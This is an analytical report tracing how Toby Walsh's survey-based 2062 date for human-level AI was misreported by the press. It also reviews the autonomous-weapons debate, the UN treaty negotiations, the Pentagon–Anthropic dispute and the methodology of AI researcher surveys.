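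The choice can move the median by several years. Suppose that 30% of a group chose 2075 or earlier, 45% chose 2100 or earlier, 35% chose "after 2100" and 20% chose "never" (these figures are invented too). Extending the line from 2075 through 2100 gives a median of about 2108. Treating "after 2100" as the year 2125 gives 2104, and treating it as 2200 gives 2114. So the 2109 and 2118 in the table are less exact than they look, but they do show that more than half of each expert group chose "after 2100" or "never" for a 90% chance.

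### From the survey to a book title

The year 2062 does not appear in the paper. It first became prominent as the title of Walsh's book *2062: The World that AI Made*, published in August 2018. Walsh seems to have combined the two expert groups. Averaging their medians of 2061 and 2065, weighted by group size, gives 2062.3. The same calculation for the 90% dates gives 2112.0, and Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, quotes the book as giving 2112 for a 90% probability. Two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, although an average of medians only approximates the median of a combined group.

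In an interview with Michael Brooks for *Baku* magazine, Walsh gave two reasons for the title. He had surveyed 300 colleagues about when machines would be as smart as humans, and 2062 was the midpoint of their dates. He settled on the title when he realised that in 2062 his daughter would be the age he was then, and he described the book as more about her future than his. The second reason has nothing to do with AI, but the survey was not precise enough to favour a rounder date, such as 2060 or 2065, over 2062. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists another survey of AI researchers, which had a 50% date of 2061.

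The book itself kept the probability. Mal Warwick's review explains that 2062 is the year by which the experts saw a 50% chance, although it gives the number of experts as 500 instead of 301. The review also quotes Walsh contrasting today's "stupid AI" with "the smart AI we will likely have in fifty or 100 years' time", which means 2068 to 2118, counting from 2018. Walsh may not have weighed this loose phrase carefully, but it is about as close as the quoted passages come to a forecast of his own, and the whole range is later than the date in the book's title.

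The publisher and the university both left out the probability when they described *2062*. The publisher's description on Apple Books says that by 2062 "we will have built machines as intelligent as us", and attributes this to leading experts. The university's release for the book, *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), says that according to the experts the feat "will be achieved in the year 2062", which presents an even chance by 2062 as a certainty in that year. Leigh Bureau's page on the book, written to promote Walsh as a speaker, is more accurate. It says that most experts think we are "likely" to have built such machines by then, which only slightly overstates a median.

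The definition changed as well. Respondents to Walsh's survey had estimated when machines would match a typical human in most professions. In an endorsement that Apple Books reprints, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson writes that machines will one day "surpass humans in all forms of general intelligence" and that, according to a survey of experts, this will happen in 2062. Walsh's survey did not cover this much higher standard.

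### The festival and the press

Walsh spoke at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in Sydney on 4 November 2018. The billing for his talk, which still appears in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Toby Walsh*, attributes the date to experts, who "estimate" that we will have created machines as intelligent as humans by 2062. UNSW's release about the talk doesn't mention any experts and presents the date as Walsh's own view: "He considers 2062 the year that artificial intelligence will match human intelligence".

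That sentence is the source of the November headlines. It is the university's paraphrase, and none of the release's many direct quotations from Walsh contains a date. He may have put it that way on stage, and it is fair to associate him with the year because he named a book after it. Still, his own university had turned the survey's median into his personal belief before any news agency covered the story.

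The release also differed from the survey on what would happen in 2062. It opens with the idea that AI will learn "unique human traits like adaptability, creativity and emotional intelligence", and says that Walsh has put a date on this "looming reality". The survey had not asked about any of these traits, and Walsh doubted that machines would acquire all of them. In an interview eight months later, he said that machines have no empathy, emotional intelligence or creativity today, and that "it's not clear if they ever will have those things" (Dege, 2019, *Artificial intelligence*).

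The Indian news agency IANS published a story the day after the talk. The version in Business Standard, *AI will match human intelligence by 2062*, takes nearly everything from the release, but its wording is firmer. The university had written that Walsh "considers" 2062 the year, while IANS wrote that he "said" AI will match human intelligence by then. The text reached other outlets within a day. Al Bawaba ran it as *AI to Parallel Human Intelligence by 2062* (2018), beneath a photograph of Sophia, a humanoid robot.

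Business Insider also covered the talk. Its article does not turn up in searches, and the closest source is a summary by the website Outer Places, copied into a 2018 blog post called *設定你的末日鐘* ("Set your doomsday clocks"). According to the summary, Business Insider attributed the date to "one expert", but the summary's headline has "Experts Say". The headline is closer to the truth, since 2062 did come from more than one expert, but only because the headline writer exaggerated. The summary also says that humanity has less than fifty years before computers enslave it, which neither Walsh nor his respondents had suggested.

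| Version | Whose date | Stated chance | What machines will match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh's paper, 2017 | 200 AI authors (2061) and 101 roboticists (2065) | 50% | A typical human in most professions |
| University release for the book, August 2018 | "The experts" | None | Human intelligence |
| Festival billing, 2018 | "Experts" | None | Human intelligence |
| University release on the talk, November 2018 | Walsh | None | Human intelligence, with creativity and emotional intelligence |
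| IANS, 5 November 2018 | Walsh | None | The same |
| Outer Places, November 2018 | "One expert"; "Experts" in the headline | None | Human-level intelligence |
| Dege, July 2019 | Walsh | None | Human smartness |

The first and most serious omission was the 50% probability. In the paper, the typical expert gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2062, but a reader of the November coverage would think that an expert had named the year. The reporting also dropped the 10% and 90% dates, which fell in the 2030s and the next century, and so hid how uncertain the typical expert was.

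The tone also reversed. Walsh's paper had used the experts' dates as evidence that there was more time than people thought, while the release and the wire story presented the same dates as alarmingly close, at "less than 50 years away". Both versions give the number correctly but compare it with different expectations. In 2017 the comparison was with readers who expected HLMI around 2039, and in 2018 with people who, according to the release, thought it unlikely or distant. The release also put the date beside a warning about autonomous weapons, which machines far short of HLMI could make possible.

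Some coverage fairly described Walsh's worries. BGR's *Oh great, AI will apparently match humans in creativity and emotional intelligence* (2018) says that he "predicts" robots as smart as humans by 2062, but it also quotes his remarks to *Time Out*. He thought the idea of robots taking over was misleading. He was "much more worried about incompetence than malevolence", meaning that people would give machines a task without thinking through how it would affect a complicated world.

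By 2019, reports of the 2062 date no longer mentioned the survey it came from. Dege explains the choice of 2062 entirely by the age of Walsh's daughter, and describes him as "convinced" that machines will be as smart as people within fifty years. The Week's *Bollywood will start using digital actors predicts AI researcher* (2019) says that Walsh "has pegged 2062" as the date by which machines that think could challenge humanity. Times Higher Education's *Rise of the killer robot* reuses the university's sentence about the year he predicts.

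### What Walsh has said about timing since

Walsh was cautious in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made chatbots famous. In a public conversation with the journalist Kerry O'Brien, which appears in Griffith University's *Navigating Artificial Intelligence*, he accepted that machines could now pass the Turing test "in some sense", because they could easily fool people into taking them for human. But he compared chatbots to autocomplete on a phone, because they produced what was probable, whether or not it was true. He said there was "a huge great distance to go" before they understood the world as people do.

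He was more willing to date a narrower forecast. He told O'Brien that fully autonomous cars would cut Australian road deaths from about 1,000 a year to almost zero within 20 or 30 years (by 2043 to 2053). Anyone with access to the accident statistics will be able to check this forecast, unlike one about HLMI.

*A world where human intelligence is no longer the pinnacle* (Suman, 2023), an interview from that year's Jaipur Literature Festival, reports that Walsh believed a shift to a world with intelligence greater than ours was "imminent". That word is Suman's, and Walsh's quoted remarks are milder. He says that people are more creative, flexible and adaptable than machines, and that "it's not clear that's always going to be true". Given how his views were reported in November 2018, the quotations are a safer guide to them than Suman's paraphrase.

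Walsh's fullest recent statement on the subject is the July 2025 article *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (Walsh, 2025). He writes that many people's timelines for AGI "are rapidly shrinking", and that the speed and scale of change surprise him more than anything else about AI. He quotes company leaders who expected AGI between 2026 and 2029, and two scientists who thought it might take decades. He does not side with either group or name a year himself. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that AI will match human intelligence, and probably exceed it, in our children's lifetime, and adds that this "might even happen in our own lifetime".

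The first of those statements is compatible with 2062, the year his daughter reaches the age he was when he wrote the book. The second suggests an earlier date. The Week gave Walsh's age as 55 in August 2019, so he would be about 98 in 2062, and AGI in his lifetime would most likely have to come well before then. He says only that we should "probably entertain" the idea, so it is hardly a new forecast, but it does suggest that he had become more open to early dates than he was in 2018, when he wrote of fifty or a hundred years. Other experts had moved in the same direction. By 2023, the AI Impacts survey put the 50% date for its own, stricter version of HLMI at 2047.

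Walsh remained relaxed about AGI itself. In the same article he argues that intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence, and that power is the real risk. An AGI would have to operate within existing power structures and compete with other AGIs. This helps to explain why he has shown little interest in revising the date. If the harm comes from what companies and governments do with AI, much of it can happen with systems below human level.

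His address to Australia's National Press Club in February 2026 was similar. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports that he had called it "AI: doom or boom?" but said that in hindsight the title should have been "boom AND doom". He spoke about scam advertisements, chatbots that had encouraged vulnerable teenagers and the lack of Australian regulation. In UNSW's account, he gave a timeframe for the future only once, when he said he feared he would be back in three or four years, saying "We tried to warn you".

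By the summer he was relying on AI in his own research. He told a German interviewer at a conference in Bremen that it helped him go through the scientific literature and prove results, and that a scientist who didn't use it would not be competitive. In the interview, which Walsroder Zeitung published in August 2026 as *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, he compared such a scientist to an astronomer who declines to use the largest telescope. The comparison still treats AI as a tool, but a far more capable one than autocomplete.

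Walsh's new book, *God AI*, came out in the second half of 2026. The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026), which announces a library talk about the book, asks what happens when AI "hits the singularity", the point at which it can keep improving itself, and says that Walsh now explores "existential risks". In 2018 he had listed ten reasons why a singularity was not inevitable, and put the odds of robots wiping out humanity at practically nil. But advertising for a book is weak evidence of its author's opinions, as the publicity for *2062* had shown. In an excerpt from *God AI*, *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) considers how a badly thought-out instruction to an advanced AI could end in disaster. This is much the same worry about incompetence that he had described to *Time Out* eight years earlier.

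In September 2026, 36 years before the date in the title of Walsh's book, OpenAI's president announced "the AGI era". Walsh was one of the experts who doubted that it had begun.

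## The warning about autonomous weapons that came with the 2062 date

The press reported the 2062 date alongside Walsh's warning about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The warning doesn't depend on anyone ever building a machine as capable as a person. In *The one job that will disappear by 2062*, an extract from his 2018 book, Walsh complains that the nickname "killer robots" makes people think of the Terminator and so of the distant future. He wrote, "It is not smart AI but stupid AI that I fear," meaning much simpler machines that he thought were less than ten years away.

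Walsh's example was the Predator, an American drone that flies itself much of the time while a soldier, typically in Nevada, decides whether to fire. He called replacing that soldier with a computer "a small technical step" that was already possible in 2018. He worried that armies would replace the soldier before a computer could do the job well. An earlier date for HLMI would therefore not strengthen his argument, and might weaken part of it, since better machines should make fewer mistakes.

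### Walsh's argument

Walsh described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. The first two made killing faster and more efficient, and he thought autonomy would do the same by removing a limit on the size of an army. Anyone who wanted to do harm on a large scale used to have to train, feed and pay soldiers and persuade them to obey. One programmer could control hundreds or even thousands of autonomous weapons, so Walsh classed them as weapons of mass destruction.

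Walsh found autonomous weapons more troubling than nuclear weapons in one respect, because they would be easier to acquire. Building a nuclear bomb takes the resources of a state, including scarce material and skilled physicists, which has kept the number of nuclear powers small. In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, a second extract from the book, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he says that a powerful autonomous army would take only "a modest bank balance". Such weapons could therefore upset stand-offs like the one between North and South Korea, and terrorists could use them.

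In his festival talk, according to UNSW's account, Walsh said that machines have no moral compass and "can't be punished", and that there was "no simple answer" to who should be held responsible instead. If an autonomous weapon kills a farmer it has misidentified as a soldier, the programmer had never heard of the farmer, the commander did not choose him as a target, and no court can try the weapon. A state could solve this problem by making commanders answerable for whatever their weapons do, much as employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes. The problem of responsibility is therefore a good reason to regulate these weapons, but a weaker reason to ban them.

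Two of his objections would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. He believed people give up "an essential part of our humanity" if they let a machine decide who lives. He also thought war should be hard to start, and that politicians should have to justify the deaths of their own soldiers.

Walsh still expected the machines to make mistakes. Robots were first used in car factories, where engineers can control the surroundings and even cage the robot to protect bystanders. A battlefield is confused and unpredictable. As evidence of how hard the task is for people, Walsh cited an investigation by the news site The Intercept into American drone strikes in the Hindu Kush, which found that nearly nine out of ten people killed were not the intended targets. He feared that machines, which understood less of the situation, would make errors "almost every time".

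The Intercept's figure does not support this very well, because it counts deaths rather than targeting decisions. A missile that hits the right man and also kills eight people standing near him produces almost exactly the same proportion. A computer that chose the same target would have produced the same result as the pilot. The figure is strong evidence that drone strikes kill people who were not the target, but it is little help in comparing machines with pilots.

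Walsh also seems to contradict himself about how the weapons would behave. He writes that they "will not commit atrocities" when listing what attracts armies to them, but that they "will not hesitate to commit atrocities" when discussing terrorists and rogue states. Both statements could be true of a machine that follows every order exactly, since its conduct would depend on who gave the orders.

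Walsh's last premise was that an arms race in autonomous weapons had begun by 2018. An open letter he helped to organise in 2015, signed by thousands of experts, had warned that one would come. The Pentagon had set aside $18 billion for new types of weapons, many of them autonomous, and Britain, Russia, China and Israel had their own programmes. He said the Samsung sentry gun that guards the border between the two Koreas was arguably an autonomous weapon already in service.

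He concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons, and 23 had already called on the United Nations (UN) to do so. He wrote that the world has usually acted against a weapon only after seeing what it does. States agreed to the 1925 protocol against chemical weapons after the First World War had shown their effects. He knew of one exception, blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had used them in war. He feared that states would wait to see the effects of autonomous weapons before acting.

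### The case against a ban

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He argues that soldiers who fear for their lives may shoot at someone they have not identified, and that soldiers who have lost friends sometimes take revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it has identified a target, and engineers need not give it anything like anger. Arkin thought that such robots, though imperfect, could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, in which case more civilians would die if nobody built them.

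Walsh called the claim that robots could be more ethical than soldiers the "most interesting and challenging argument" for autonomous weapons. He replied that nobody yet knew how to build a weapon that would follow humanitarian law. He expected researchers to work this out eventually, but thought that enemies could then hack the weapons and make them behave unethically.

By conceding this, Walsh turned much of the disagreement into one about timing. If machines will one day be good enough, their present incompetence is a reason to wait rather than to ban them permanently. Hacking remains a danger, but an enemy can also interfere with a piloted drone, and Walsh called its radio link the weakest part. Autonomy increases the possible scale, because one flaw in shared software could affect thousands of weapons at once.

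Walsh gave a better answer at the 2024 Sydney Writers' Festival, in *Dark Technologies*, a conversation with Richardson and Loewenstein. He repeated that the machines of the day would make "a lot more errors", but also argued that they would change when and how countries fight. A president who can send drones without risking American soldiers may be more willing to use force, and so inflame a conflict he meant to end. As an invented example, suppose piloted drones make ten attacks that kill four civilians each, and more careful autonomous drones make thirty attacks that kill two each. Civilian deaths per attack halve, but the total rises from 40 to 60. Arkin could therefore be right about every attack, and the weapons could still make war worse. Whether they would depends on how much more often governments would fight, which nobody knows.

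Another objection is that nobody could verify a ban. A piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, so an inspector could examine every drone a country owns and still not know whether it was obeying the ban. Walsh's remark that only a small technical step separates the two strengthens this objection. His answer was that chemical weapons are also cheap and easy to produce, and states have banned them anyway. That shows states can ban a cheap weapon, but it does not solve the problem of detection. Nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory can identify, whereas the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person approved its attack.

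Opponents also say that a ban would bind only the countries willing to obey it. Walsh pointed out that countries do not build chemical weapons to deter the few that might use them, because they have other military, economic and diplomatic means of deterrence. This argument is persuasive if cheating brings only a modest advantage. But Walsh also expected autonomous drones to keep working when an enemy jams piloted ones. If he was right, an invaded country could suffer badly for obeying the ban.

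### Drones in Ukraine and Sudan

Drones have become central to several wars since 2018. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes US defence secretary Pete Hegseth as calling them "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and attributing most of that year's casualties in Ukraine to them. Deen also cites a *New York Times* report that drones have made tanks, armoured carriers and helicopters largely obsolete at the Ukrainian front. The UN said drone attacks in Sudan reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, over a single weekend.

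It is much less clear how many of these drones were autonomous. Deen calls them all autonomous, but a drone without a pilot on board is not necessarily autonomous, and nothing in his article shows that a machine chose the targets. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel, Russia, US oppose UN members talks about regulating 'killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but does not describe a specific case.

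Many systems fall between piloted and autonomous drones. Software may keep a drone on course towards a target that its operator has picked, or suggest targets for an officer to approve. Neither would count as a lethal autonomous weapon if a person really makes the decision, although an officer who approves a suggestion every few seconds exercises little judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the coalition Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Her description is broad enough to include these intermediate systems.

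The case specialists have discussed most is from Libya in 2020. In 2021, a UN panel reported that one side had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not say whether any had killed someone that way. Such attacks are hard to confirm for the same reason a ban would be hard to verify.

ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that a joint appeal by the two organisations in August 2026 described a race towards greater autonomy in weapons as "already well underway". But *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reports that they warned the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which such weapons could target people. The organisations had good reason to publicise a confirmed attack of this kind, so their wording suggests that they did not think they had one.

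### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has not ruled out autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's directive on them, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could comply by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

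In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, partly over autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* traces the dispute to negotiations over a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted to keep its safeguards against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon would not accept limits set by a private contractor. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work.

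Anthropic's argument about weapons was close to Walsh's. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports the company's view that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. Anthropic held this view even though its model, Claude, is far more capable than anything Walsh could have had in mind in 2018. The Pentagon answered that AI companies should not dictate how the military conducts its operations, which is a reasonable position on who should decide but does not address whether the models are reliable.

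The dispute became public in February, when President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Fortune, 2026). Trump also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Anthropic sued. In March, federal judge Rita Lin suspended the measures. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her objection to the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. In August, she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. MeriTalk lists the grounds as free speech, due process and the law on how agencies make decisions.

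Her ruling protects a company's right to object but does not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another company's AI. The dispute also continued after the ruling. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, then said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He may have meant a second designation under a different statute, which Anthropic was contesting in another court.

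The scope of "all lawful purposes" depends largely on what the law forbids. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so their lawfulness depends on general rules of war, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted by large majorities for resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions.

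The countries that matter most for a ban often do not vote with the majority. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the 2024 resolution. The 15 countries that abstained included China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Many of the countries in these two groups have invested heavily in military AI.

Each resolution first goes to the Assembly's disarmament committee, where fewer countries tend to vote. Support there rose from 156 states in November 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025) to 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The 2025 text names several of the dangers Walsh had described, including an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to non-state groups. But Assembly resolutions are not binding, and this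 one called for a different body to finish preparing for possible negotiations, not for a ban.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

That body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons. One of the protocols is the ban on blinding lasers that Walsh cited as a precedent. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

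In 2023 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text that defines the weapons.

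The next step was a review conference, which met from 16 to 21 November 2026. At the start, Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak and blocked the agenda, so the delegates had to hold the whole week's discussions informally. Most nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last two days. He favours a treaty, but his account of the result matches the news reports.

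| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
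| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol would have been a treaty, whereas an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines. By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had given up the commitment to binding rules, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that Russia's representatives had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

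Under the final text, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains the legal disagreement behind the result. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written for machines that choose targets. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

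The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a softened agreement to extend the discussions by two years. That seems fair, although the new mandate has an end date and calls for a complete instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one.

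According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the treaty that the UN and the Red Cross want would ban only autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the operator cannot predict. A predictable system that shoots down incoming missiles would presumably remain legal, but Arkin's robot soldier would be banned because it targets people, even if it behaved ethically.

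Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the most committed states were increasingly prepared to do this if the convention remained blocked. They could follow the Oslo Process, in which a group of states banned cluster munitions by a separate treaty in 2008. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. It might still put pressure on them by making the weapons less acceptable, which is roughly what Walsh hoped a ban would do.

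### How Walsh's expectations have fared

Walsh was right about the arms race, at least in the sense that armies are competing to make their weapons more autonomous. He was also right that politicians would be slow to act. He wrote in 2018 that countries would choose "in the next few years" whether to allow these weapons, but eight years later they have postponed the choice until after 2028. Support for binding rules has grown far beyond the 23 states he listed, although the 98 states now counted as supporters include some that are only open to negotiating.

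He feared that the world would not ban autonomous weapons until it had seen them used, but even seeing them used may not be enough. Drones of various kinds have killed large numbers of people in Ukraine and Sudan, and this has not persuaded the major military powers to accept a treaty. It has probably made some countries more reluctant, because they have seen how useful drones are.

Walsh's other predictions remain unsettled. In 2018 he expected simple autonomous weapons in less than a decade, or before 2028. If he meant only that armies would have the technology, he said it already existed in 2018. If he meant that armies would regularly let machines choose whom to kill, public evidence does not yet show that they do. The war in Sudan suggests that a force can use drones without a superpower's budget, but it does not show that one programmer can command thousands of them, since each drone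 may have its own pilot. To test his prediction about errors, researchers would need to know who or what chose each target, and armies seldom publish that information.

He predicted that by 2062 the US Air Force would have more drone pilots than all its other pilots combined. This seems to conflict with his point, made shortly before, that autonomous drones would let the Air Force do without drone pilots. Both claims could be right only if the number of other pilots fell even faster.

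### Superintelligence and defence planning

People who work in defence now read about much earlier dates than 2062. In November 2026 Defense One, a news site about the US military, published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline cites experts saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. The reason given is that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. The article does not show that military planners believe such forecasts.

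In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI, but did not commit itself to a date for AGI's arrival. This is ordinary contingency planning. A military can prepare for an event it considers unlikely if the consequences would be large enough, so the committee's existence does not show how likely anyone in the Pentagon thinks AGI is.

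The quarrel with Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. A department that expected superintelligence within a year or two might have avoided a break with one of the few companies likely to build it, or it might have been especially anxious not to depend on a supplier that could refuse its requests. In public, both sides argued about the use of existing models.

The treaty talks are moving more slowly than some forecasters expect AI to advance. They expect AI to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, the first of the expert group's two years of drafting. If they are right, the delegates who meet at the end of 2028 will have to decide on rules for systems far more capable than the ones they discussed in Geneva.

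## Surveys of AI conference authors, 2016 to 2024

About seven months before Walsh sent out his questionnaire, machine-learning researchers answered a similar question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts has since put the question to conference authors three more times. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so this series tracks changes of opinion better than unrelated polls would. It also shows how much the reported year depends on the wording of the question and the calculations applied to the answers.

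In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. HLMI here has the strict meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| AI Impacts survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
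|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date from the 2016 survey is almost the same as the 2061 and 2065 that Walsh's two expert groups gave for a much easier definition. To compare their results with Walsh's, Grace and colleagues used 2057, presumably the median of the individual answers, so the respondents with the harder definition gave the earlier date. Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs and took the similar results as a sign that machine-learning researchers think like other AI experts. Respondents may have ignored the wording, but it is also possible that the machine-learning researchers expected faster progress than Walsh's experts did, and that the harder definition happened to cancel out the difference.

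Respondents' backgrounds made a bigger difference in 2016. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. The overall forecast would therefore have been earlier if more respondents had studied in Asia. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia still expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the other respondents did.

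### From 2060 to 2047 in one year

Expert opinion hardly moved for the next six years. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in late 2019, including some who had answered in 2016, and got a 50% date of 2060. They loosened the definition to "every or almost every task" that humans can currently do. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that they also changed many other questions, which limits comparison. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022, again with NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors, and also got a 50% date of 2060.

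A year later, the forecast date was 2047. Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the obvious explanation for the change is that these systems impressed people who had not expected them so soon. A change in the sample is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found that expanding from two publication venues to six had no notable effect on opinion.

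The forecasts for narrower tasks barely moved. Respondents in both years gave dates for the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. The dates for 21 tasks became earlier and those for 11 became later, with an average shift of one year. This is odd, because the forecast for machines that can do everything, including these tasks, moved 13 years earlier. Distant dates have more room to move, but that explains only part of the difference. Many respondents may have answered the HLMI question from a general sense of how fast the field was progressing, without considering the individual tasks.

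The latest survey dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers had again brought forward their forecasts for advanced AI. In mathematics, they expected to wait about thirty years, and events have tested that forecast more severely than any other in the survey.

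### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to them. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for its scale. A computer picks the two numbers that make

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible, where p₁ is the probability the respondent attached to the year t₁, F(t₁) is the fitted curve's value for that year, and so on. The next step is to average the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

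A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 10%, 55% and 85%, the average would be 50%, and the headline date would be 2047.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of the curves fitted very poorly. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined result barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

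The averaging matters more, because it gives a higher probability of HLMI by early dates, and a lower one by late dates, than the median respondent does. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2030 at 2%, 5% and 53%. The median is 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean to 20%. If they put the chance by 2100 at 30%, 95% and 99%, the median is 95%, but the one low answer reduces the mean to 75%. These figures are invented, but Adamczewski found the same pattern in every question he checked.

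He used medians instead, though he had very low confidence that they were an improvement. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root for n forecasts, because it gives extreme answers their full weight. If two forecasters answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the first forecaster lowers the 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the other method gives 1.0%. This method fails on the AI Impacts data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the combined forecast to 0% or 100%.

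His other large change was to combine the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labour, giving each question equal weight.

| Calculation from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

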